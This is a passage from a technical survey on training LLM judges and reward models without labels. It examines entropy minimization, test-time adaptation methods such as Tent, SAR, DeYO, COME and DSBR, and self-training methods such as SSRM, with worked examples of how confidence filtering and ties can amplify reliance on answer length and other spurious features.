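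The linear margin loss from the previous section reverses the effect of easy pairs, because its push does not weaken as confidence grows. With that loss and the same rescaling, b rises from 0.3 only if ties make up more than about 44% of pairs when clear pairs differ by 2, or 66% when they differ by 5. With exp(−|m|), the thresholds are 21% and 3%. A constant push therefore has an advantage in this example, where the verdicts on clear pairs are almost always correct.

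Tie rates in real comparisons cover this whole range. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators judged 13.8% of pairs to be ties on overall quality, 38.4% on naturalness, 42.7% on relevance and 72.4% on truthfulness. These percentages are not directly comparable with the thresholds above, which depend on the units chosen for quality and length. But they suggest that the same unlabeled pairs could be fairly safe for training a judge of overall quality and unsafe for training a judge of truthfulness.

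In the same study, when the annotators saw a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time on average, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Nobody had sharpened these judges on the test pairs, so unlabeled training would start from this preference for longer answers, and the ties would reinforce it. However, only one annotator labeled each pair, so some of the ties may be small differences that another person would have noticed.

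### Length, tone and agreement in real answers

The theorem also assumes that the spurious feature is independent of the signal in the unlabeled data. A developer can arrange this for colored digits by assigning the colors at random. But a language model's answers already have a length, tone and formatting, and these often correlate with quality, or at least with what people prefer.

In the judge example, such a link changes the thresholds considerably. Suppose length differences in the clear pairs no longer average zero, while ties stay as they were. The table shows how many ties are now needed for b = 0.5 to beat b = 0.3.

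| Clear pairs in which the better answer is longer | Share of ties needed |
|---|---|
| 16% | 54% |
| 50% (no link) | 31% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 84% | 6% |

When better answers tend to be longer, length and quality usually push the margin the same way, so a higher length weight does little to reduce the judge's decisiveness on clear pairs. Whether sharpening strengthens or removes the reliance on length then depends almost entirely on ties. If better answers tend to be shorter, the clear pairs do more to counteract an increase in the length weight.

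The link is moderate in human data. Annotators in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues favored the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, with ties split evenly, while twelve judges did so in 64.9%. For overall quality, judges and people favored the longer answer about equally often when the two answers were similar in length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favored it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. Longer answers also differ in content, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of length.

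The link can also change direction from one dataset to another. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that, in three sets of preferences between answers about images, the chosen answer was longer in 31.5%, 59.8% and 67.8% of pairs. A developer with unlabeled pairs cannot tell which direction the link takes in them, because that requires knowing which answers are better.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published evidence and concluded that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information, so length is not a purely spurious feature. Reward models give higher scores to longer answers when the extra text adds content, though the relation levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The failure rate on requests for which people wanted the longer answer more than doubled under two methods that suppressed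 length. The right weight on length therefore varies from request to request, and a loss that measures only confidence provides no way to find it.

Evidence in the same review shows that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it states greater confidence, and that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. Agreement with the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict which answer people prefer. Confident tone and agreement with the user are part of the signal when the label is human preference, but they are spurious when the label is correctness, and sometimes favor the wrong answer. The unlabeled loss is the same in both cases. Whether training strengthens such a feature depends on whether it tends to favor the same answers as the other features the judge already uses, since features that agree raise each other's weights.

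A feature that usually agrees with the better answer can account for most of a judge's accuracy. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about an image and tend to favor the more informative answer, whether or not it matches the picture. In the original data, this preference was misleading in 32% of pairs, and the judges reached more than 65% accuracy. On data balanced so that the preference was misleading in half the pairs, accuracy fell to just above chance. Sharpening on the original data would be unlikely to reduce the preference, since it agrees with the better answer about two-thirds of the time.

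Without any labels, a developer can weaken the link with length by training only on pairs of equally long answers. In the example above, ties would then have a margin of zero and would not change the weights, while clear pairs would still raise the weight on quality. But other surface features would remain. *The Devil Is in the Details* balanced its test sets so that chosen and rejected answers were equally long, and tested reward models that could read the answers but not see the images. Their accuracy dropped only slightly and stayed far higher than it should have been without the images.

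*UNMASK* (2026) searches text datasets for surface patterns that predict the label, and it found many in a set of chosen and rejected answers. In the mathematics subset, answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had about 23 times higher odds of being chosen. In the factuality subset, section headings predicted that an answer was chosen, while words such as "renowned" and "famous" predicted that it was rejected. Word count still predicted rejection in a subset designed to be neutral in length. None of 95 candidate patterns predicted the label in a subset on following precise instructions, although the search may have missed subtler patterns. Any of the predictive features could replace length in the example, and the most prominent feature of a text in a language model may not be the one a developer has in mind.

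### When the most confident predictions are the worst

Training only on confident predictions can fail to avoid the push from ties. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) shows this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures that place waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. In the test pictures, background and type of bird are unrelated, so the independence that Chen and colleagues assumed does hold.

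The paper divides the test pictures into four groups by type of bird and background. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the classifier was least accurate on the quarter of pictures with the lowest entropy, where it was most confident. Maps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that confident correct predictions relied mainly on the bird, while confident wrong ones relied more on the background. A filter that keeps low-entropy pictures would therefore keep many of the worst errors, and a confidence threshold can select biased pairs for a reward model in the same way.

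*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* calls a training example harmful if an update on it brings the average scores of the two classes closer together. For a classifier that scores a weighted sum of features, the condition is

ŷ·v(x)·(μ₊ − μ₋) < 0,

where v(x) is the example's list of features, ŷ is its predicted label (+1 or −1), and μ₊ and μ₋ are the average features of the two true classes in the test data. An entropy step adds a positive multiple of ŷ·v(x) to the weights, so the product shows whether the step widens or narrows the gap between the classes. Confidence affects only the size of the step. A highly confident example can thus be harmful if its prediction rests mostly on features that went with the label in training but no longer do.

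This definition has limits for judges. Suppose a judge with b = 0.3 compares two equally good answers, the first of which is 2 units longer. It prefers the first answer, and the update raises the length weight. If length is unrelated to quality, the average gap between the classes does not change, so the pair is not harmful under the definition. But the update still adds noise to every other margin, the effect that Chen and colleagues analyzed.

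When longer answers tend to be better, a pair the judge gets wrong can fail to count as harmful. Suppose the first answer is worse by 0.5 but longer by 3. The same judge gives it a margin of 0.42 and picks the wrong answer. Suppose also that when the first answer really is better, it is better by 2 and longer by 1 on average. The product then has the sign of (−0.5 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 2, which is positive, so the mistaken pair doesn't count as harmful. Training on it raises the length weight, which widens the average gap but makes this kind of mistake more likely.

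### Destroying the object to test a prediction

*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* proposes a remedy called DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object". It cuts each picture into a grid of patches, typically four by four, and shuffles them, which destroys the object's shape but keeps colors and textures. DeYO then measures how much the probability of the original prediction drops. A large drop means the prediction depended on shape, while a small one means it depended on something that survived the shuffling, such as the background. DeYO normally trains only on pictures with low entropy and a large drop, and gives more weight to those that score best on both measures.

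The table compares it with three other methods on Waterbirds and on a set of colored digits. Tent is plain entropy minimization, while EATA and SAR skip images with high entropy. The digits are a harder test than the ones Chen and colleagues used, because color matched the class in 80% of training images but only 10% of test images.

| Method | Digits, average | Digits, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
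|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4% | 20.1% | 83.2% | 64.9% |
| Tent | 57.1% | 9.8% | 83.0% | 54.1% |
| EATA | 60.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% | 52.4% |
| SAR | 58.4% | 12.4% | 82.6% | 53.4% |
| DeYO | 78.2% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 73.9% |

On Waterbirds, Tent left average accuracy almost unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy by 11 points. Another method, SENTRY, raised average accuracy to 85.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy to 60.9%. A developer who measured only average accuracy would have missed the drop under Tent and considered SENTRY a success.

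These results limit the conclusions we can draw from the theorem. The Waterbirds classifier began with 83% average accuracy, about the same as the ten-digit classifier that improved from 82% to 91%, and its background feature was independent of the label. Entropy minimization still made it worse on the group where the background was most misleading. One likely reason is that the background initially contributed more to its margins than the theorem allows. The training also differed, since Tent adjusts only a network's normalization layers (which rescale its internal signals) and uses each picture once. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* itself describes the theorem's assumptions as hard to meet in practice.

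DeYO's extra test also helps identify correct predictions where the spurious link is weaker. On 50,000 photographs with heavy artificial noise, the unadapted classifier was right on 49.1% of low-entropy pictures whose prediction depended on shape, and on 33.5% of those whose prediction did not. On Waterbirds, selecting pictures by the shape test alone worked better than combining it with an entropy filter. DeYO was modestly slower than Tent, taking 114 seconds for the 50,000 photographs against 86. However, the fall in probability required to pass the test was 0.5 for the two biased datasets and 0.2 or 0.3 for the others, so a developer who does not know how biased the data is would have to guess which value to use.

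A similar test for judges would scramble the content of both answers, keep their lengths, and compare the verdicts before and after. When the judge with b = 0.3 sees a pair with equal lengths and a quality difference of 2, its confidence is 87%, and it falls to 50% after scrambling removes the quality difference. When it sees two equally good answers, one of them 3 units longer, its confidence is 71% both before and after scrambling, so the test would exclude the pair.

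It is hard to scramble an answer in a way that removes its quality and nothing else. With birds, the experimenters knew that shape was the feature to destroy. Shuffling the sentences of a proof ruins it, but shuffling a list of correct facts leaves it nearly as good. A sound verdict on two such lists would stay the same after shuffling, so the test would wrongly discard it as based on length.

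## Lessons from image classifiers adapted at test time

Most of the evidence on how sharpening behaves over a long training run comes from image classifiers, because researchers can check their predictions against true labels that the training didn't use. Much of this research concerns test-time adaptation, in which a developer updates a trained model on the unlabeled inputs it receives in use. A network trained on clear photographs is less accurate on noisy or blurred ones, and adaptation is meant to recover the lost accuracy.

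### How Tent works

Tent, the method behind much of this work, minimizes only entropy. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (*Tent*, 2020) observed that predictions on damaged photographs were more often right when their entropy was lower, and that heavier damage raised the entropy. They hoped that lowering the entropy would undo some of the harm.

Tent changes only a network's normalization layers. Each layer takes an internal signal x, subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

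x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

For each batch of unlabeled images (64 for ImageNet, 128 for smaller datasets), Tent does the following:

1. It replaces the μ and σ from the original training with the mean and standard deviation of the current batch.
2. It predicts a class for every image and averages the entropy of the predictions.
3. It takes one gradient step on γ and β to lower that average, and leaves all other parameters alone.

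The step comes after the predictions, so it affects only later batches. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated every parameter instead, the network never did better than it had without adaptation. They used batches because optimizing a single prediction has the trivial solution of giving all the probability to the leading class. This solution is harder to reach with a batch because the images share parameters.

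On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0%, against 49.9% for the first step alone. On a harder change, from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. It also brought no improvement on two newly collected sets of ordinary photographs, which differ from the training images in natural and unknown ways. Even where Tent worked, on damaged CIFAR-100 images, the change in entropy was only weakly correlated with the change in the labeled loss, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

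Renormalization, the first step, doesn't use entropy but can account for most of the benefit. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested 75 combinations of damage type and severity on small photographs. Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.29 percentage points, and renormalization alone raised it by 12.17. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly under mild damage that the original classifier already handled with at least 90% accuracy.

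Language models generally normalize each input separately, so they have no batch statistics to refresh. A judge could therefore gain only from the entropy step.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

*The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) ran Tent for 50,000 steps on several collections of damaged photographs. Accuracy rose at first and later fell, and the turning point varied with the data.

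To find out why, they studied the network's embeddings, the list of features it computes for each image just before the final layer. Tent leaves the final layer fixed, so it can change a prediction only by moving the embedding. They used the silhouette score to measure how much closer each image lay to its own cluster than to neighboring ones, and what they call shift distance to measure how far the cluster centers lay from the average embeddings of undamaged photographs of each class.

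The clusters tightened in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. During the rise, cluster tightness correlated with accuracy at 0.70. During the fall, the clusters drifted away from the embeddings of undamaged photographs, and this drift correlated with accuracy at −0.79. A likely explanation is that the final layer learned where each class lay during the original training, so it misclassifies images in a tight cluster that has moved. The correlations alone do not prove that the drift causes the decline in accuracy.

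*Dynamic Duos for Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) notes that confidence rises under Tent whether or not accuracy does. As in the collapses described earlier, developers therefore can't tell from the loss when accuracy starts to fall. They could stop early, but a number of steps that is safe for one dataset may be too many for another.

### Training only on mistakes

Press and colleagues also tested whether Tent depends on the images that a classifier already labels correctly. They set aside some moderately noisy photographs for testing and removed every correctly labeled image from the rest. This removed 45% of the images, including many of those with the most confident predictions. Predictions on the removed images had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the full set.

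The classifier's top guess was initially wrong for every remaining image. Adapting on these images still raised accuracy on the test images by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when Tent used all the images. Accuracy rose by 7.88 points even after the researchers removed every image whose true class was among the classifier's top ten guesses.

This experiment did not lower accuracy, as it should have if sharpening only entrenched errors. The result suggests that much of the useful change comes from tightening clusters, which does not require correct labels. Images of one class can move closer together even when the classifier gives them all the same wrong label, and the improvement extends to other images because the parameters are shared. The share of correct pseudo-labels therefore poorly predicts the effect of training. However, the experiment lasted only 1,000 steps, so it does not contradict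 the later decline.

Judges also may not benefit in the same way. When a classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, a wrong label can still be informative, as when it mistakes one breed of dog for a similar one, but a judge choosing between two verdicts can only be wrong by picking the opposite of the right one.

The judge from the previous section adds up weighted differences in quality and length. Suppose both weights are positive and the judge picks the worse answer. That answer must be longer, by enough to outweigh its lower quality. Training on that verdict lowers the weight on quality and raises the weight on length, whichever of the three losses the developer uses. If this judge trained only on its mistakes, every step would make it rely more on length. A neural network might do better because it can also change its features, but the experiment on images doesn't guarantee that.

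### Why adaptation collapses

Standard tests of Tent use moderately sized batches of shuffled images that all have the same type of damage. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, which introduced the SAR method, changed these conditions one at a time. The table shows Tent's accuracy on heavily damaged ImageNet-C images for three networks that use different kinds of normalization.

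| Network | No adaptation | One image per batch | Images sorted by class | 15 types of damage mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | 18.0% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 30.6% | 21.5% | 22.0% | 13.4% |
| ViT-B/16, layer normalization | 29.9% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 16.5% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve 0.1% accuracy. Batch normalization explains much of the loss of accuracy in the first row. One image is too small a sample to estimate a mean and a standard deviation. Estimates from images of a single class reflect the class as well as the image damage, and a mixture of damage types gives an average that suits none of them.

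Group and layer normalization compute their statistics separately for each image, which avoids these problems. Networks that use them can still collapse, and average accuracy may hide this. On sorted images, ViT-B/16's overall accuracy rose from 29.9% to 47.3%, but its accuracy fell from 15.8% to 7.7% on snow and from 6.7% to 1.4% on one kind of noise.

In one run that collapsed, the gradients grew suddenly and then shrank almost to zero as the network came to assign every image to the same class. In a run with milder damage, the gradients stayed within a stable range. According to the paper, a few images with large gradients can disrupt the network enough to start the collapse.

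### Filters, flat minima and resets

SAR combines three defenses. One is an entropy filter, which skips images on which the network is unsure. This is an indirect way to skip images with large gradients. No single cutoff on gradient size would work, because the normal size varies with the network and the damage to the images.

The next defense is to seek a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the parameters barely affect the entropy, so that one disruptive image should do less harm. At each step, SAR finds the small parameter change that would raise the entropy most, computes the gradient there, then undoes the change and updates the parameters with that gradient. The last defense is the reset described earlier, which restores the parameters the model had before adaptation when the average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

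The table shows what each defense added on images sorted by class.

| Training | ResNet-50, group normalization | ViT-B/16, layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 24.6% | 47.6% |
| With the filter | 31.7% | 53.1% |
| With the filter and flat-minimum search | 37.0% | 54.5% |
| With all three defenses | 37.0% | 58.2% |

The reset helped ViT-B/16 only on snow and frost, where the network had collapsed despite the other defenses. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which extends the same work, reports that the reset was needed only three times in all its experiments with SAR.

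Like the confidence thresholds discussed earlier, the filter lets confident errors through, because a low-entropy prediction can still be wrong. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that only about 60–70% of the images passing such a filter had correct predictions. The filter also weakens during training, because training makes the network that computes the entropy more confident, and after a collapse every image would pass.

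The usual cutoff, 40% of the maximum entropy, is also stricter when there are fewer classes. With 1,000 classes, an image passes even if the classifier splits its probability evenly among 15 of them, whereas with two verdicts, a pair passes only if the judge is at least 92% confident.

Stricter filtering also has drawbacks. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that confidence filters may discard useful hard examples when confidence is poorly calibrated. Such filters can also leave the model barely adapted. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested their own version of EATA, which combines filters with a penalty for moving away from the original parameters. Its average gain was 12.25 points, almost the same as the 12.17 from renormalization alone.

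Niu and colleagues looked for signs of collapse inside the network instead of in its predictions. To measure one sign, which they call inequity, they average the features of images from different classes and give the result to the final layer. An unbiased classifier should not favor any class when given this average, so a confident prediction reveals a bias. In a run that collapsed, inequity grew faster and faster from early on. Another sign, redundancy, is how strongly the features correlate with one another. It stayed stable while accuracy was improving and rose sharply when the collapse began.

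Their extended method, SAR², adds penalties for both. It applies them to a stored average for each predicted class, so they still work when a batch contains only one image. In a long run through all the types of damage, with images sorted by class and no resets, SAR² reached 49.3% accuracy with the group-normalized ResNet-50, compared with 27.4% for SAR. DeYO and another method, which both select images by their outputs, fell to nearly zero accuracy on some types of damage.

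### Leaving room for "I do not know"

In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) also found that filtering was not enough. When they trained only on the most confident predictions for snowy images, accuracy still rose briefly and then collapsed. They concluded that the loss was at fault because it rewards certainty on every image, including those the model has no good basis for classifying.

COME, short for "conservatively minimizing entropy", adds an option for uncertainty. For K classes with scores fₖ, let S be the sum of exp(fₖ). The method then assigns

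belief in class k: bₖ = (exp(fₖ) − 1)/S, and uncertainty: u = K/S.

These quantities add up to 1, and COME minimizes the entropy of the whole set. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving everything to u, which amounts to answering "I do not know".

Trained classifiers would rarely use this option without a further constraint, because they usually start by assigning much more belief to one class than to uncertainty. COME therefore also keeps u close to its value in the original model. In practice, it ignores the part of the gradient that would change the overall size of the scores, so training can't raise confidence simply by enlarging them. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as long as u stays close to its original value, confidence on each image has an upper limit, which is lower for images the original model was less certain about.

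They tested the two parts separately with Tent on ImageNet-C.

| Loss | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst type of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entropy | 52.8% | 10.6% |
| With the uncertainty option | 52.7% | 10.4% |
| With the constraint | 60.9% | 25.5% |
| With both | 61.2% | 51.7% |

The constraint produced nearly all the average gain, but the worst case needed both parts.

The difference was largest in a run through 15 types of damage without resets. SAR began at 52.0% accuracy, fell to 0.1% by the tenth type and averaged 30.4%, below the unadapted network's 39.8%. Replacing its entropy loss with COME raised the average to 65.1%. Plain Tent, which has none of SAR's defenses, averaged 59.8% on the same sequence, so a safeguard that helps in one setting can fail badly in another.

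An option to express uncertainty seems well suited to judges, since many answer pairs are nearly tied. However, COME's formula doesn't work for a standard reward model. Bradley-Terry training uses only the margin between two scores, so their overall level isn't a reliable measure of uncertainty. Scores of 1 and 0 have the same margin as scores of 3 and 2, yet COME's uncertainty value u is 0.54 for the first pair and 0.07 for the second. A judge that can declare a tie or abstain would be a better starting point.

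### When classes merge before adaptation starts

*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, a 2026 study of medical images, traces collapse to the merging of clusters mentioned earlier, which happens before the first training step. For example, a new scanner or tissue stain can move images of one class across the classifier's boundary, so the classifier predicts another class too often.

One of the datasets contains images of breast tissue that is either normal or cancerous, so the classifier has two possible predictions, like a judge that compares two answers. This classifier had trained on data from a different hospital. The table shows how often a network predicted the listed class before and after entropy minimization.

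| Test images | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue, hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Entropy minimization nearly removed a moderate bias at hospital 4, but at hospital 5 it worsened a severe bias until the network no longer detected any tumors. These examples suggest that a developer should measure bias before training begins, though they do not establish how severe a bias must be to be dangerous.

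The study's remedy, DSBR, gives every predicted class equal influence. It divides each image's entropy loss by the number of classes times the share of recent images with the same predicted class. If a network classifies 85% of images as normal and 15% as cancerous, each "normal" prediction has a weight of 0.59 and each "cancerous" prediction a weight of 3.33. The two groups then contribute equally to the loss if their average entropies are the same.

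On the tissue images, average accuracy with a ResNet-50 was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with DSBR. Although Tent raised the average slightly, its accuracy fell to about 50% for a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs. No pair collapsed this way with DSBR.

DSBR can hurt accuracy when the classes arrive unevenly. On ImageNet-C images sorted by class, its default version reached 42.2% with ViT-B/16, while Tent reached 53.0%. A version of DSBR that averaged over more batches reached 56.2%.

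### From images to pairs of answers

The medical remedy works best when the true classes are about equally common. A hospital may not know what share of its images show tumors, but a developer who trains a judge on answer pairs can balance the classes without labels by including every pair in both orders. The first answer is then better exactly as often as the second, so a judge that picks the first answer 69% of the time must have a position bias, which DSBR would counteract. The inequity test also has a simple equivalent, since the average features of pairs shown in both orders should produce a tie.

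Without this precaution, a judge's training data can easily become unbalanced. Suppose a developer always places a new model's answers first and an older model's second. If the new model is usually better, most correct verdicts will favor the first position. This imbalance resembles the one in the tests with images sorted by class. Training on all the mathematics problems before all the essays could resemble the long runs through different types of image damage.

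Like AdaDEM's correction for dominant classes, this balance does little to correct a judge's preference for longer answers. When a judge marks single answers as right or wrong, there is no natural balance between the two verdicts. If 90% of the answers are right and the judge marks every answer correctly, DSBR would give each "wrong" verdict nine times the weight of a "right" one.

The two phases that Press and colleagues found are harder to apply to judges. Tightening clusters can help an image classifier because all pictures of a geyser should receive the same label. But answer pairs with the same verdict may differ greatly in how much better one answer is. A judge that reads both answers together could learn to treat a slight advantage and a large one alike, which would make it more decisive but less informative.

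A reward model's margins cannot form two tight clusters once three answers have different scores. If A beats B by 5 points and B beats C by 5, then A must beat C by 10. Entropy minimization could still push the answers towards a "good" group and a "bad" group, with similar scores within each. That might suit mathematics problems with a single correct result, but it would discard real distinctions between essays.

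Image damage, such as fog obscuring a geyser, doesn't change the correct label, so the embeddings of clear photographs remain a sensible target. But when a judge grades answers from a stronger model or on an unfamiliar subject, the features that marked a good answer in its training data may no longer do so. Keeping the judge close to its original embeddings would then preserve an outdated standard.

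## Reward models trained on their own preference labels

Researchers have also trained reward models on unlabeled answers, usually by self-training, which repeats pseudo-labeling over several rounds. This often raises average accuracy by a wide margin, but it can also strengthen a bias that the average doesn't show.

### The self-training loop

He and colleagues introduced semi-supervised reward modeling (SSRM) in 2024. Their main judge reads a request and two answers and outputs A or B. The probability of that letter is its confidence. Training has four steps:

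1. Train the judge on a small set of labeled pairs.
2. Let it label every unlabeled pair with the answer it prefers.
3. Keep the pairs on which its confidence is at least 80%, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.39.
4. Train it further on the labeled and kept pairs together, then return to step 2.

The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, before and after three rounds. PairRM was already a reward model, so its training skipped step 1 and used no labeled pairs in the loop.

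| Judge | Labeled pairs | Before | After | With every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM | 0 | 58.0% | 70.1% | – |

Self-training closed about three quarters of the gap to full labeling for Gemma and almost nine tenths for Llama. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Gemma kept more pairs as its confidence rose, from about 135,000 in the first round to 231,000 in the second, and the number then leveled off.

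Gemma's added confidence was at least partly justified. Before self-training, it was underconfident, with many predictions near 50%. Self-training raised its confidence and brought it closer to its accuracy. Its labels also became more useful for training a small language model. He et al. trained one on the new labels, and it scored 2.29 on MT-Bench, as graded by GPT-4, compared with 1.76 for one trained on Gemma's labels from before self-training.

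The unlabeled pairs came from existing preference datasets with the labels hidden. Each pair already had a winner, so this data may contain fewer near-ties than new pairs a developer samples.

### A higher average with a weaker category

RewardBench has four categories, and the judges did not improve equally in all of them. The table shows accuracy before and after self-training.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
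|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 90.8% → 94.4% | 36.0% → 35.7% | 31.4% → 53.8% | 51.6% → 66.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.1% → 98.3% | 40.8% → 59.2% | 62.4% → 85.7% | 76.1% → 93.6% |
| PairRM | 90.2% → 91.5% | 53.3% → 43.0% | 39.8% → 88.9% | 48.8% → 57.1% |

PairRM's average rose by 12 points, but all of that gain came from Safety. Its average over the other three categories fell from 64.1% to 63.9%, and its Chat Hard score dropped below chance. He et al. attribute such trade-offs to length, because Chat tends to reward longer answers and Chat Hard simpler ones. A judge that prefers longer answers more strongly would do better on Chat and worse on Chat Hard.

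Gemma's weakness on Chat Hard came from the labeled data. Its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 36.0% during the initial supervised training, and training on every label raised it only to 37.5%. Self-training preserved this weakness, but Llama improved by 18 points on Chat Hard. He and colleagues suggest that a larger model has enough capacity to handle both categories, although the two judges also started with different numbers of labels.

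Category scores are only indirect evidence of a length bias, since the pairs in Chat and Chat Hard differ in more than length. SSRM's experiments measured accuracy and calibration, but did not vary an answer's length while holding the rest of it fixed.

### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own wrong labels becomes more certain of them, so it is likely to repeat them in the next round. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues studied this process, known as confirmation bias, in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with most of the labels hidden. During basic pseudo-labeling, the classifiers became much more certain of their wrong predictions.

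Two changes reduced the problem. The first, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% truck has a 70/30 label. This discourages extreme confidence. The second puts at least 16 labeled images in every batch of 100. With 500 labeled images in total, random batches would contain only about one each. The table shows the error on validation images.

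| Training | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pseudo-labeling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Networks trained on the labels alone had test errors of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Those networks used extra regularization, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that basic pseudo-labeling helped when the starting network was fairly good and hurt when it was poor.

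The same experiments varied the weight on entropy minimization, the part of the training loss that rewards certainty. The loss also included a balance term, which discouraged putting every image in one class. With both remedies, 500 labeled images and a weak balance term, raising the entropy weight from 0.1 to 2 increased the error from 22.9% to 84.0%. Random guessing would give 90%. With a stronger balance term, an entropy weight of 0.4 reduced the error from 23.5% to 13.7%, but a weight of 2 raised it to 25.9%. Arazo and colleagues could see the error fall and then rise because they had 5,000 labeled validation images, ten times the number of labeled images used for training.

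SSRM keeps its labeled pairs in every round, which gives Gemma and Llama some protection against confirmation bias. PairRM had no labeled pairs, and it was the only one of the three judges whose accuracy on Chat Hard fell substantially. Confirmation bias could explain the drop, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

### How a confidence threshold can strengthen a length bias

A confidence threshold can make pseudo-labels both more accurate and more biased. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs, and the longer answer is better in 800 of them. The judge labels 85% of those pairs correctly, but only 35% of the pairs where the shorter answer is better. The threshold then keeps the following pairs.

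| | Longer answer better | Shorter answer better | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct verdicts | 680 | 70 | 750 |
| Pairs kept | 480 | 60 | 540 |
| Correct verdicts among kept pairs | 456 | 12 | 468 |

The threshold raises label accuracy from 75% to 87%. But the longer answer is labeled better in 504 of the 540 pairs kept for training (93%), although it is better in only 80% of the original pairs. Those 504 labels are the 456 correct verdicts in the left column and the 48 wrong ones in the middle column.

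Part of this increase comes from selection. The judge is more often confident when the longer answer is better, so these pairs make up 89% of those kept. The rest of the increase comes from wrong labels.

The developer would not discover this by counting how often the judge prefers longer answers overall. Before filtering, the judge picks the longer answer in 680 + 130 = 810 pairs, or 81%, which almost matches the true rate because its errors in the two groups nearly cancel out.

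Suppose further training teaches the judge to pick the longer answer every time. It would agree with 93% of its training labels, and its accuracy on the original 1,000 pairs would rise from 75% to 80%. But it would be wrong on all 200 pairs where the shorter answer is better. On a test where the shorter answer is better in half the pairs and the longer answer in the other half, its accuracy would fall from 60% to 50%.

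Adding reliable labels weakens the length shortcut but doesn't remove it. If the developer mixed in 540 correctly labeled pairs from the same population, length would still predict 87% of all the training labels.

### Biases present before self-training

Real reward models start with biases, as the judge in the example does. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they prefer length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so the two rewrites differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature.

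Across reward models and prompted language-model judges, 39.4% of verdicts went against the human majority. A feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences, but −0.12 with people's.

The reward models' training data contained weaker forms of some of these tendencies. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon tests. Self-training from such a judge would turn its confident preferences for jargon into labels.

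Running the same test before and after each round would show whether a preference had grown. The test would need to cover several features, since suppressing one bias can strengthen another.

### Filtering labels and writing reasons

*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) adds more filters to the loop. It trained a judge that writes its reasons before giving a verdict. Most preference datasets contain verdicts without reasons, so the researchers first trained a separate model on about 40,500 examples to write an argument for a given verdict. This model wrote arguments for a million labeled pairs, and the judge learned from them.

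The judge then went through three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 new unlabeled pairs. It labeled the pairs, the other model wrote the arguments, and the judge trained on the combined data. To reduce errors, Wang and colleagues took the majority verdict from several runs on each pair and discarded verdicts below a confidence threshold. They also removed examples with missing, malformed or overlong reasons.

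When the argument-writing model produces several arguments for one verdict, a formula selects among them:

score = −log P(argument | pair, verdict) / log P(argument).

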